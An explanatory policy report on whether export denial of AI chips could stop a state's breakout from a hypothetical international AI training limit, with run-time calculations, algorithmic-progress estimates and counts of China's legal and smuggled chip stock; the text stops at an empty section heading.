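# Chips already held by a treaty violator and the limits of export denial during breakout

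## What is being compared when export denial meets a breakout

Export denial is a state's refusal to supply another state with AI chips, the equipment that makes them, or the parts and services that keep them working. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and several proposals for an international limit on AI development would deny exports to states that stay outside the agreement or break it. But a state that broke the agreement would still have the chips it already held, and might finish a forbidden training run on them in weeks or months. A cut in supply affects only chips that have yet to arrive. Whether it can matter in time depends on how long each step takes and what the run still needs.

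### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. Its work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and its speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip and the usual yardstick, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much computing power, whatever chips supply it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the unit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a model treaty they drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They concede that memory also matters in training but judge that speed matters more.

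In a training run, chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. At the frontier this takes thousands of chips working together, and the result is a file. Deployment, also called inference, means running the finished file to answer questions or write code. Training and deployment use the same chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model on that fact, in which serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all draw on one pool of computing power, so using more for one leaves less for the others. A state that keeps its data centres busy with deployment that an agreement permits therefore also keeps much of what it would need for a forbidden training run.

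Proposed agreements limit the FLOP used in training because nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be. FLOP can be counted, and hardware is easier to monitor than software. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the model treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². A single H100 at its full rated speed would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about two years.

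The ceiling is a guess, as its drafters admit. They set it low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms have been cutting the FLOP needed for a given capability about threefold each year. Other proposals set it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower the ceiling, the sooner a violator crosses it. A run planned for 10²⁶ FLOP passes 10²⁴ after one per cent of its length. A violator may therefore break the rule months before it finishes a frontier model, and finishing the model is what matters for a breakout.

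No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026, so any violation is hypothetical, although the chips and the export controls are real. The closest thing to an agreement is a series of talks between Washington and Beijing. After a summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these steps limits anyone's training runs. Finke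 (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, has to assume both the cap on training and its signatories, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

### What carries over from uranium

The word "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. Breakout time is commonly defined as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon (Heinonen, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, 2015). Lengthening it was one of the most important criteria for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (Brookings, 2015). Breakout time depends on a state's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it already holds, and how far it has enriched that uranium. These factors can make a large difference. The estimate for Iran fell from at least a year under the deal to probably less than a week by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research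 Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent a bomb requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

In AI, a breakout is a state's dash to a forbidden capability after it stops complying with an agreement, openly or in secret. Breakout time runs from the start of that dash to the end of a frontier training run. The nuclear comparison fits well in one respect, because chips, like uranium enrichment equipment, have both permitted and forbidden uses. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how the operator runs it.

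Other parts of the comparison fit less well. Enrichment uses up uranium, but a training run uses up time and electricity and leaves the chips ready for the next run, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than the material inside it. The closest thing to half-enriched uranium is probably a model trained before the agreement took effect, since a violator could continue training it. Scher and colleagues set a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of such models, a tenth of their ceiling for new ones.

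Nuclear and AI breakouts also end at different points. Nuclear breakout time is counted only until the state has the material for a weapon, which it must still build. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the remaining steps: converting uranium gas to powder, making the metal core, assembling the other components and fitting the result to a missile or other delivery vehicle. A finished AI model needs far less further work because the chips that trained it can start running it almost at once. Other states would therefore have little of the extra time that weapon-building gives them in the nuclear case.

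### Stock and flow

A state's chip stock is the AI chips on its territory and under its control. The flow is what it adds by buying, smuggling or manufacturing more. Export denial reduces the flow and leaves the stock alone. (Chips that a state rents abroad over a network are outside its stock, and the country that hosts them can cut off access.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a state holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and imports another 10,000 at the end of every month. Over three months it has 330,000 chip-months of computing. A perfect embargo from the first day cuts that to 300,000, a loss of nine per cent. Over three years, if no chips wear out, the same embargo cuts the total by 64 per cent. Even a perfect embargo therefore takes effect slowly, and it mostly limits what the state can do later.

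Proposals for AI agreements treat old and new chips as separate problems. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish tracking new chips, which starts at a handful of factories, from finding existing ones, which may be anywhere. Scher and colleagues argue that the second problem does not fade as new chips come to outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. They seem right, since a stock big enough for one forbidden run stays big enough however many chips other countries install, and better algorithms let the same stock do more.

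The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves existing chips in place under monitoring. They acknowledge that a state that decided to violate the agreement might move too quickly for others to stop it. If the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to keep present-day AI in use, and rely on verification and a readiness to enforce the agreement. Gan adds that if states keep installing chips for permitted work during a pause, each year of compliance makes a later breakout faster.

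### Two conditions for stopping the first run

Several intervals must pass before an embargo can affect a run. The first is detection time, which runs from the start of the violation until other states know of it. An older, similar definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was the maximum time between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. Governments then need time to decide. The last interval is the denial lag, the time from a decision to cut supply until the target has measurably less computing power than it would have had. Shipments already on the way, dealers' inventories and smuggling can lengthen this lag.

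How quickly a violation must be detected depends on what the violator holds. The IAEA accounts for this in its inspection planning with "conversion time", the time needed to turn a given material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates this at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. Similarly, a state with more chips leaves less time for detection because it can finish the same run sooner.

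Denial can stop the first forbidden run only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Detection time, decision time and denial lag together are shorter than the run.
2. The run needs something that has not yet arrived.

A hypothetical state has 100,000 H100-equivalents installed and connected, and needs three months on them to complete a forbidden run. It starts on 1 January. Other states find out on 10 January, agree on an embargo on 20 January and halt all shipments that day. The embargo blocks 10,000 more chips that the state expected on 31 January. Two months of the run remain at that point, so the embargo has easily met the first condition. The run still finishes at the end of March because it does not depend on the blocked chips, and an embargo on 2 January would not have changed that.

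Suppose instead that the state had planned the run for 150,000 chips, with 50,000 still on order when the embargo began. The embargo would block those 50,000, but the state could do the same work on the 100,000 chips it has in four and a half months instead of three, assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. A shortage of chips therefore mostly delays the run. To stop it outright, an embargo would have to block something the state can neither do without nor make at home, perhaps the networking equipment that joins the chips together.

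Chips may also be in the country without being ready to use. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to complete, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build is expected to take twelve. If a violator still had to build a data centre, other states would have a longer response window, the time in which a response to a detected violation can still change the outcome. (Gan calculates this window as the time a country needs to catch up with its rival, minus the delay in putting a response into effect.) Other states could use the extra months for export denial only if the construction depended on imports.

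### Open and covert breakouts

In an open breakout, the state does not try to hide its decision. The Arms Control Association's *SECTION 1*, a background chapter on Iran, describes the nuclear version as a crash programme in which the state ejects inspectors and tries to produce weapons-grade material, mainly at declared sites, before anyone can disrupt the effort. In the AI version, the state would use a large declared chip stock for one run. Detection time would be close to zero, which helps with the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, since the state can wait to break out until everything it needs has arrived. Monitoring offers little protection here. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they look to export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, more forceful disruption.

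A covert breakout would use a smaller, hidden stock. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely by its cooling equipment. Below that size, the building starts to look like an ordinary commercial one. This threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. If a state conceals its site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. Nuclear estimates have a similar gap, since the one-year figure for Iran assumed that it would use declared facilities, while the US government thought covert ones more likely.

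A forbidden run takes longer with fewer chips, which should give other states more time to respond, but they could lose all of that extra time if they discover the run late. There would also be less trade for export denial to stop, because no exporter would knowingly supply the secret site under an agreement that tracked every new chip. Other states could still stop the country's legal imports, either as a penalty or to keep them from being diverted. But the hidden chips would already be running by then, and once the secret was out, the government could add its declared chips and finish the run openly.

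## Calculating how long a training run takes on a given number of chips

A hidden site with 10,000 chips and a national stock of a million could carry out the same training run, but the hidden site would need about a hundred times as long. The run is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so its length depends on how fast the chips get through it:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

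Multiplying the terms in brackets gives the number of useful operations the chips together perform each second. Halving any one of these terms doubles the run time.

### Where the numbers come from

A common approximation of the total for a language model is six operations per parameter per token of training data, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. Developers of the leading closed models usually publish neither number, so Epoch estimates the total for some of them from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose FLOP it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A run time based on such an estimate carries the same error, so a calculated 30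 days could easily be two weeks or two months.

Peak speed depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. At 16 bits, the H100's rated speed rounds to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the same rounded figure. The H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits, so a developer whose training method tolerates the lower precision can halve the length of the run.

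Precision also affects how analysts count chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. The conversion also holds for 16-bit training if a chip, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If so, Rubin chips counted as 100,000 H100-equivalents would do 16-bit training only as fast as about 45,000 H100s.

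Utilisation is the least certain term. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the whole cluster may stop when a part fails. Dean assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent, at 8-bit precision, when they estimate what training runs cost, but neither figure is a measurement.

A leak about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, allows a rough check. OpenAI apparently trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to some 8,300 H100s and at full speed would have performed about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 31 per cent. Epoch worked out its estimate from the hardware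 and the duration, so it must have assumed a utilisation of its own, which weakens the check. Still, 30 to 50 per cent seems a fair range for an experienced developer. A state with unfamiliar chips, or with chips at several distant sites, might do worse.

### The table

At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A hundred thousand of them perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ per day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. The other entries are calculated the same way.

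| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1.12 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 6 days | under 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 58 days | 26 days |

The first column represents roughly the size of site that could escape satellite detection. The last represents a large national stock of chips, although one American data centre already exceeds it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

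If utilisation falls to 30 per cent, every time in the table grows by a third, so 29 days becomes 39 and 145 days becomes 193. At 50 per cent, every time shrinks by a fifth, to 23 and 116 days in the same two cases. Utilisation as low as 20 per cent would only double the times. An error in utilisation therefore matters less than an error in the size of the run or the number of chips, either of which could be wrong by a factor of five or ten.

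A separate Epoch AI calculation gives a similar answer. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete that many runs in a month. Twenty such runs total 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at that rate a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a week.

In Lee's calculation, however, the data centre does many runs side by side. A single large run is harder to speed up with more chips, because each training step starts from the result of the last, and beyond some point extra chips do little to shorten a step. The entries of a few hours or days are therefore the least reliable in the table. A state with such an entry has far more computing power than the run needs, but the run would probably take longer than the table shows.

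### How big a frontier run is in late 2026

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the FLOP used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the leading models of 2026 would probably have used well over 10²⁶ FLOP.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's training needed. Epoch's list seems to support this, since it gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for an older model, Claude Opus 4, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative.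 Anyone who overestimates the size of a run will overestimate breakout time by the same factor.

Nesov points out in backslashN's thread that a statement about "most" models would still be true if Anthropic's top models had used more compute. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, a predecessor of the company's best public model, used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 87 days on 100,000 chips. He expects a larger Anthropic model, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

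The table's 10²⁶ row therefore describes a typical strong model of 2026, and the 5 × 10²⁶ row describes the largest run so far. Runs of 10²⁷ will probably come in 2027. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he did not expect one before then.

Smaller runs may matter too. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish's reason is that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models. If a forbidden capability needed only 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips could reach it in about a month. At 10²⁶, the same site would need more than nine months, which would give other states a far better chance of finding the site before the run finished.

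### Why real runs take months

GPT-4's training run lasted more than three months, while the table implies that 100,000 H100s could repeat it in six days. Companies have used much of their additional chip capacity to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models and found that training runs had even lengthened, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

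Companies also need their chips for other work. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ run would have occupied around half of them for three months. The formula gives a little under four months for 250,000 chips. He told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Dean expects the leading company to use only about a fifth of its computing power for training runs by the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If all of them could have worked on one run, they would have finished 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days.

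A government in a breakout could suspend commercial services for a month and put every suitable chip on the forbidden run. It would also have a reason to hurry that companies lack, since other states might cut off its power or attack its data centres. The durations of commercial runs are therefore a poor guide to how short a run could be, although they show that developers can keep a large run going for three months.

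There is also a limit to how long a training run is worth continuing, because a developer commits to the chips and methods it has at the start, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. In a simple version of the argument, the best length is one year divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. Epoch assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips give 1.35 times as much performance for the money. Multiplying these gives a combined improvement of about 4.05, whose natural logarithm is 1.40, and a year divided by 1.40 is 8.6 months.

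Epoch adds that a developer can probably connect new chips to a run already under way, with some engineering effort. A violator could therefore start training before its last imports arrived.

### Better algorithms shorten breakout time

A state's chip stock may stay the same for years while the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling. Better training methods and better data can both reduce it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and related a model's capability C to its training FLOP F:

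C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra FLOP, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models in the same generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays constant while b rises by that much, ln F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. This cuts FLOP by a factor of e to the power 1.77, or about 6.

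Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because k is hard to estimate. Two of the Llama generations imply a rate of four- or fivefold, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result they distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Their method also assumes the same rate of progress for small and large runs, which they lacked the data to test. The threefold rate in Epoch's work on run length is a reasonable lower figure to use alongside their sixfold one.

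Dividing the total FLOP by six accounts for a year of this progress at the central rate. The next table shows how long a state with the same chips would then take to match a model that needs the listed FLOP today.

| FLOP needed today | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1.12 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 48 days | 5 days | 1 day | 10 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 241 days | 24 days | 5 days | 2 days |
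| 10²⁷ | 16 months | 48 days | 10 days | 4 days |

The change matters most for small stocks. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in seven weeks instead of nine and a half months. At a threefold rate, it would need 96 days.

Breakout time shrinks like this only if the target capability stays fixed. So far the frontier has kept moving because developers have combined better algorithms with more FLOP, so a state trying to match the newest model on a fixed stock of chips has needed a training run about five times as long each year. If an agreement froze the frontier, the forbidden capability would stay the same, and each improvement in algorithms would shorten the run needed to reach it for every state that still had its chips.

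Such an agreement would also give a state with few chips a reason to wait. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP begun today would take four years on 10,000 chips. At a sixfold rate, the state could instead wait 13 months and then complete the run in less than seven, finishing about 20 months from now. Because it could comply with the agreement while it waited, only the run would count as breakout time, and other states would have seven months to respond rather than four years.

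This assumes that the improvements continue and that the violator learns of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic research as well as training. That should slow the decline in breakout time, but a ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large clusters, and a violator could continue the research in secret. According to backslashN, another proposal, *Plan A*, would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. BackslashN doubts this still holds after Anthropic's disclosure, because a cluster too small to attract monitoring may soon be large enough to be dangerous.

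Nesov replied that it depends on how much FLOP the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that new methods in 2026 have made training about three times as efficient since Anthropic trained Fable 5.0. If so, matching that model would now take 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶, or 29 days on 100,000 chips instead of 87. This is one outsider's estimate, but McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

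### What the table leaves out

A real breakout could take longer than the first table suggests, because the formula describes a single run that goes to plan. It leaves out failed runs, perhaps some stages of training, and the time a cautious developer would spend testing its model before relying on it. Some of these would add much more time than others.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a modern model first learns from large amounts of text, in pretraining, and then practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, in reinforcement learning. The second stage used to be cheap, but Transformer reported that by late 2025 the training after pretraining was starting to cost about as much as pretraining itself. An estimate that covers only pretraining could therefore be too low by a factor of two. Anthropic has clarified that its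 figure includes reinforcement learning, backslashN reports, so the 10²⁶ row needs no correction for this, but the larger rows might.

Failed runs are harder to quantify, because laboratories usually keep even the size of their training runs secret and have less reason to publicise the ones that went wrong. If a state got halfway through a run, found a fault and had to start again, the whole effort would take one and a half times as long. Careful preparation makes this less likely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers run experiments first to be sure of the algorithms before committing to a large run. A state planning a breakout could do much of this testing beforehand, at least on runs small enough for the agreement to allow. A state that had never trained a frontier model would be more likely to lose time to failed runs.

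Safety testing adds little to breakout time, which ends when training does. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement, but a violator doesn't need to announce anything. The state would want to check that the model worked, and it could do so while using it.

Other omissions make the training times in the table too long. A state that trained at 8-bit precision with 50 per cent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, would finish two and a half times as fast as the table shows. It might also save time by starting from an existing model.

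A corrected range has to allow for errors in both directions. The lower figures below assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation. The upper figures assume 16-bit training at 30 per cent utilisation, with a failure halfway through that forces a restart. For the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper figure also assumes that reinforcement learning doubles the total compute.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1.12 million chips |
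|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12–58 days | 2–12 days | 1–5 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 58–579 days | 12–116 days | 5–52 days |

The upper figures assume that everything goes wrong at once, and the lower ones assume a developer as good as the best companies. For a prepared state, a reasonable planning figure is one to two months for a 10²⁶ run on 100,000 chips, and one to three months for a 5 × 10²⁶ run on 500,000. So the objection is right that the first table is somewhat optimistic, but the delays would at most quadruple the times in it. A year of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' central rate would divide those times by six.

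## Counting the chips a state holds and can join in one run

How long a training run takes depends on how many chips a violator can use, and that number is an estimate for every country. China is the best-documented case, because American export controls gave researchers a reason to count its chips. It probably had a little under 2 million H100-equivalents on its own territory at the end of 2025, and may have had more than 3 million by the middle of 2026. But the largest Chinese data centres that researchers have measured hold only around 80,000 each. To use many more than that in a breakout, the state would have to make chips at many sites work on the same run.

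### The world total and China's part of it

Epoch AI calculates its world total of AI chips from sales data. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists the sources as earnings reports, other company disclosures, and coverage by analysts and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the total as 20.2 million chips, apparently for the end of 2025. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies or unknown owners.

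Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 3.36 million is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as about 5 per cent of the total. The error was nearly as large as everything Epoch attributed to China. Epoch had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category, so if Koopmanschap and Barten used the older data, their figure is about a million too high.

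The 1.12 million figure probably counts only chips that China had bought legally or made itself, because Epoch did not add smuggled chips to its ownership data until the end of April.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer count that starts from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade records give a fair idea of where the chips go. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their computing power because it relies more on weaker chips, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. Epoch AI's *AI chips* states that the 10 per cent includes chips China makes itself, and that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

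Epoch finds that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 33 million by mid-2026, a tenth of which is 3.3 million. The true number could easily be a million higher or lower, because the growth figure may not fit those exact months and customs records can show the wrong destination for goods that pass through a third country.

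Counting chips site by site gives much smaller numbers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such counts for China as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Koopmanschap and Barten report that even worldwide, Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15 per cent of the chips. A government facing a breakout might therefore know roughly how many chips the violator owned but not where most of them were, unless its intelligence agencies knew more than the public does.

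### Chips that reached China despite the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal supply chains. Epoch reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

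The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes it lies between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases totalled 300,000 H100-equivalents, the full total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent. Two of the known cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and most of the allegations have yet to be proven in court. ChinaTalk, which ran a similar simulation, raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

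ChinaTalk estimates that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. These two estimates and a third agree reasonably well, but they are not independent, because both later ones are based partly on the think tank's work.

Trade data offer a partial check on Epoch's total. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest case on Epoch's list, $2.5 billion corresponds to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch's total. However,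 the trade data cover only one country's trade with China, and some of the servers may have been ordinary ones without AI chips.

The newest figure, from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is much larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. The article was published on 4 December by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. For years the firm has seen more AI chips leave the supply chain than turn up in data centres outside China. It also cites trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The category also includes general-purpose servers, but the average price, around $400,000 a unit on some routes, suggests that many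 of the servers contain AI chips. The evidence for a large flow is good, but the exact figure is harder to judge because it rests partly on private data.

Converting gigawatts to chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more work per watt. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts, or about two kilowatts each. If each is worth 2.5 H100s, the usual figure for that generation, 1.5 gigawatts comes to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Both conversions assume that the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, and the number is higher if it covers the chips alone.

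Either result is more than double Epoch's median, but SemiAnalysis also counts most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026, which would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the price used above. Adding Epoch's 660,000 for the earlier years gives 1.3 million, so the Epoch and SemiAnalysis estimates may not be far apart. The two estimates largely cover the same chips, so adding them would count those chips twice.

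Counts of individually documented cases are at the other extreme. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. In trade data, it found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million. Kondi (2026) says in *Covert Compute* that these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They confirm that restricted chips reach China but are almost no help in estimating the total. The same report examines a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. Epoch's estimate already includes the company's missing chips. Most of the hardware isn't missing, since Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips at the company's own sites.

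### Adding up the counts for China

ChinaTalk's count is the most complete. It estimates that China holds 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, of which 460,000 were bought legally, 452,000 were smuggled and 904,000 were made at home. Epoch's figures give nearly the same total, 1.78 million, from 1.12 million plus 660,000 smuggled. This agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch. ChinaTalk also counts about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are not part of the stock.

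| Count | Covers up to | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from Epoch data | end of 2025 | 1.12 million | not given | Legal imports and Chinese chips |
| Epoch AI | end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk | about end of 2025 | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | All of the above, plus chips rented abroad |
| Epoch AI's 10 per cent share, converted | mid-2026 | about 3.3 million | not given | Imports and Chinese chips |
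| Nanos and colleagues, converted | late 2026 | 1.5–1.9 million | not given | Restricted Nvidia chips |

Two other figures help to check these. A colleague of ChinaTalk's analyst worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly one petaFLOP per second at 16 bits, so the official figure would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted at 16 bits, or half that if they counted at 8 bits.

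None of these totals excludes worn-out chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese chips always reach their advertised speed. Both problems would make the usable stock smaller than the table suggests.

### The largest known sites

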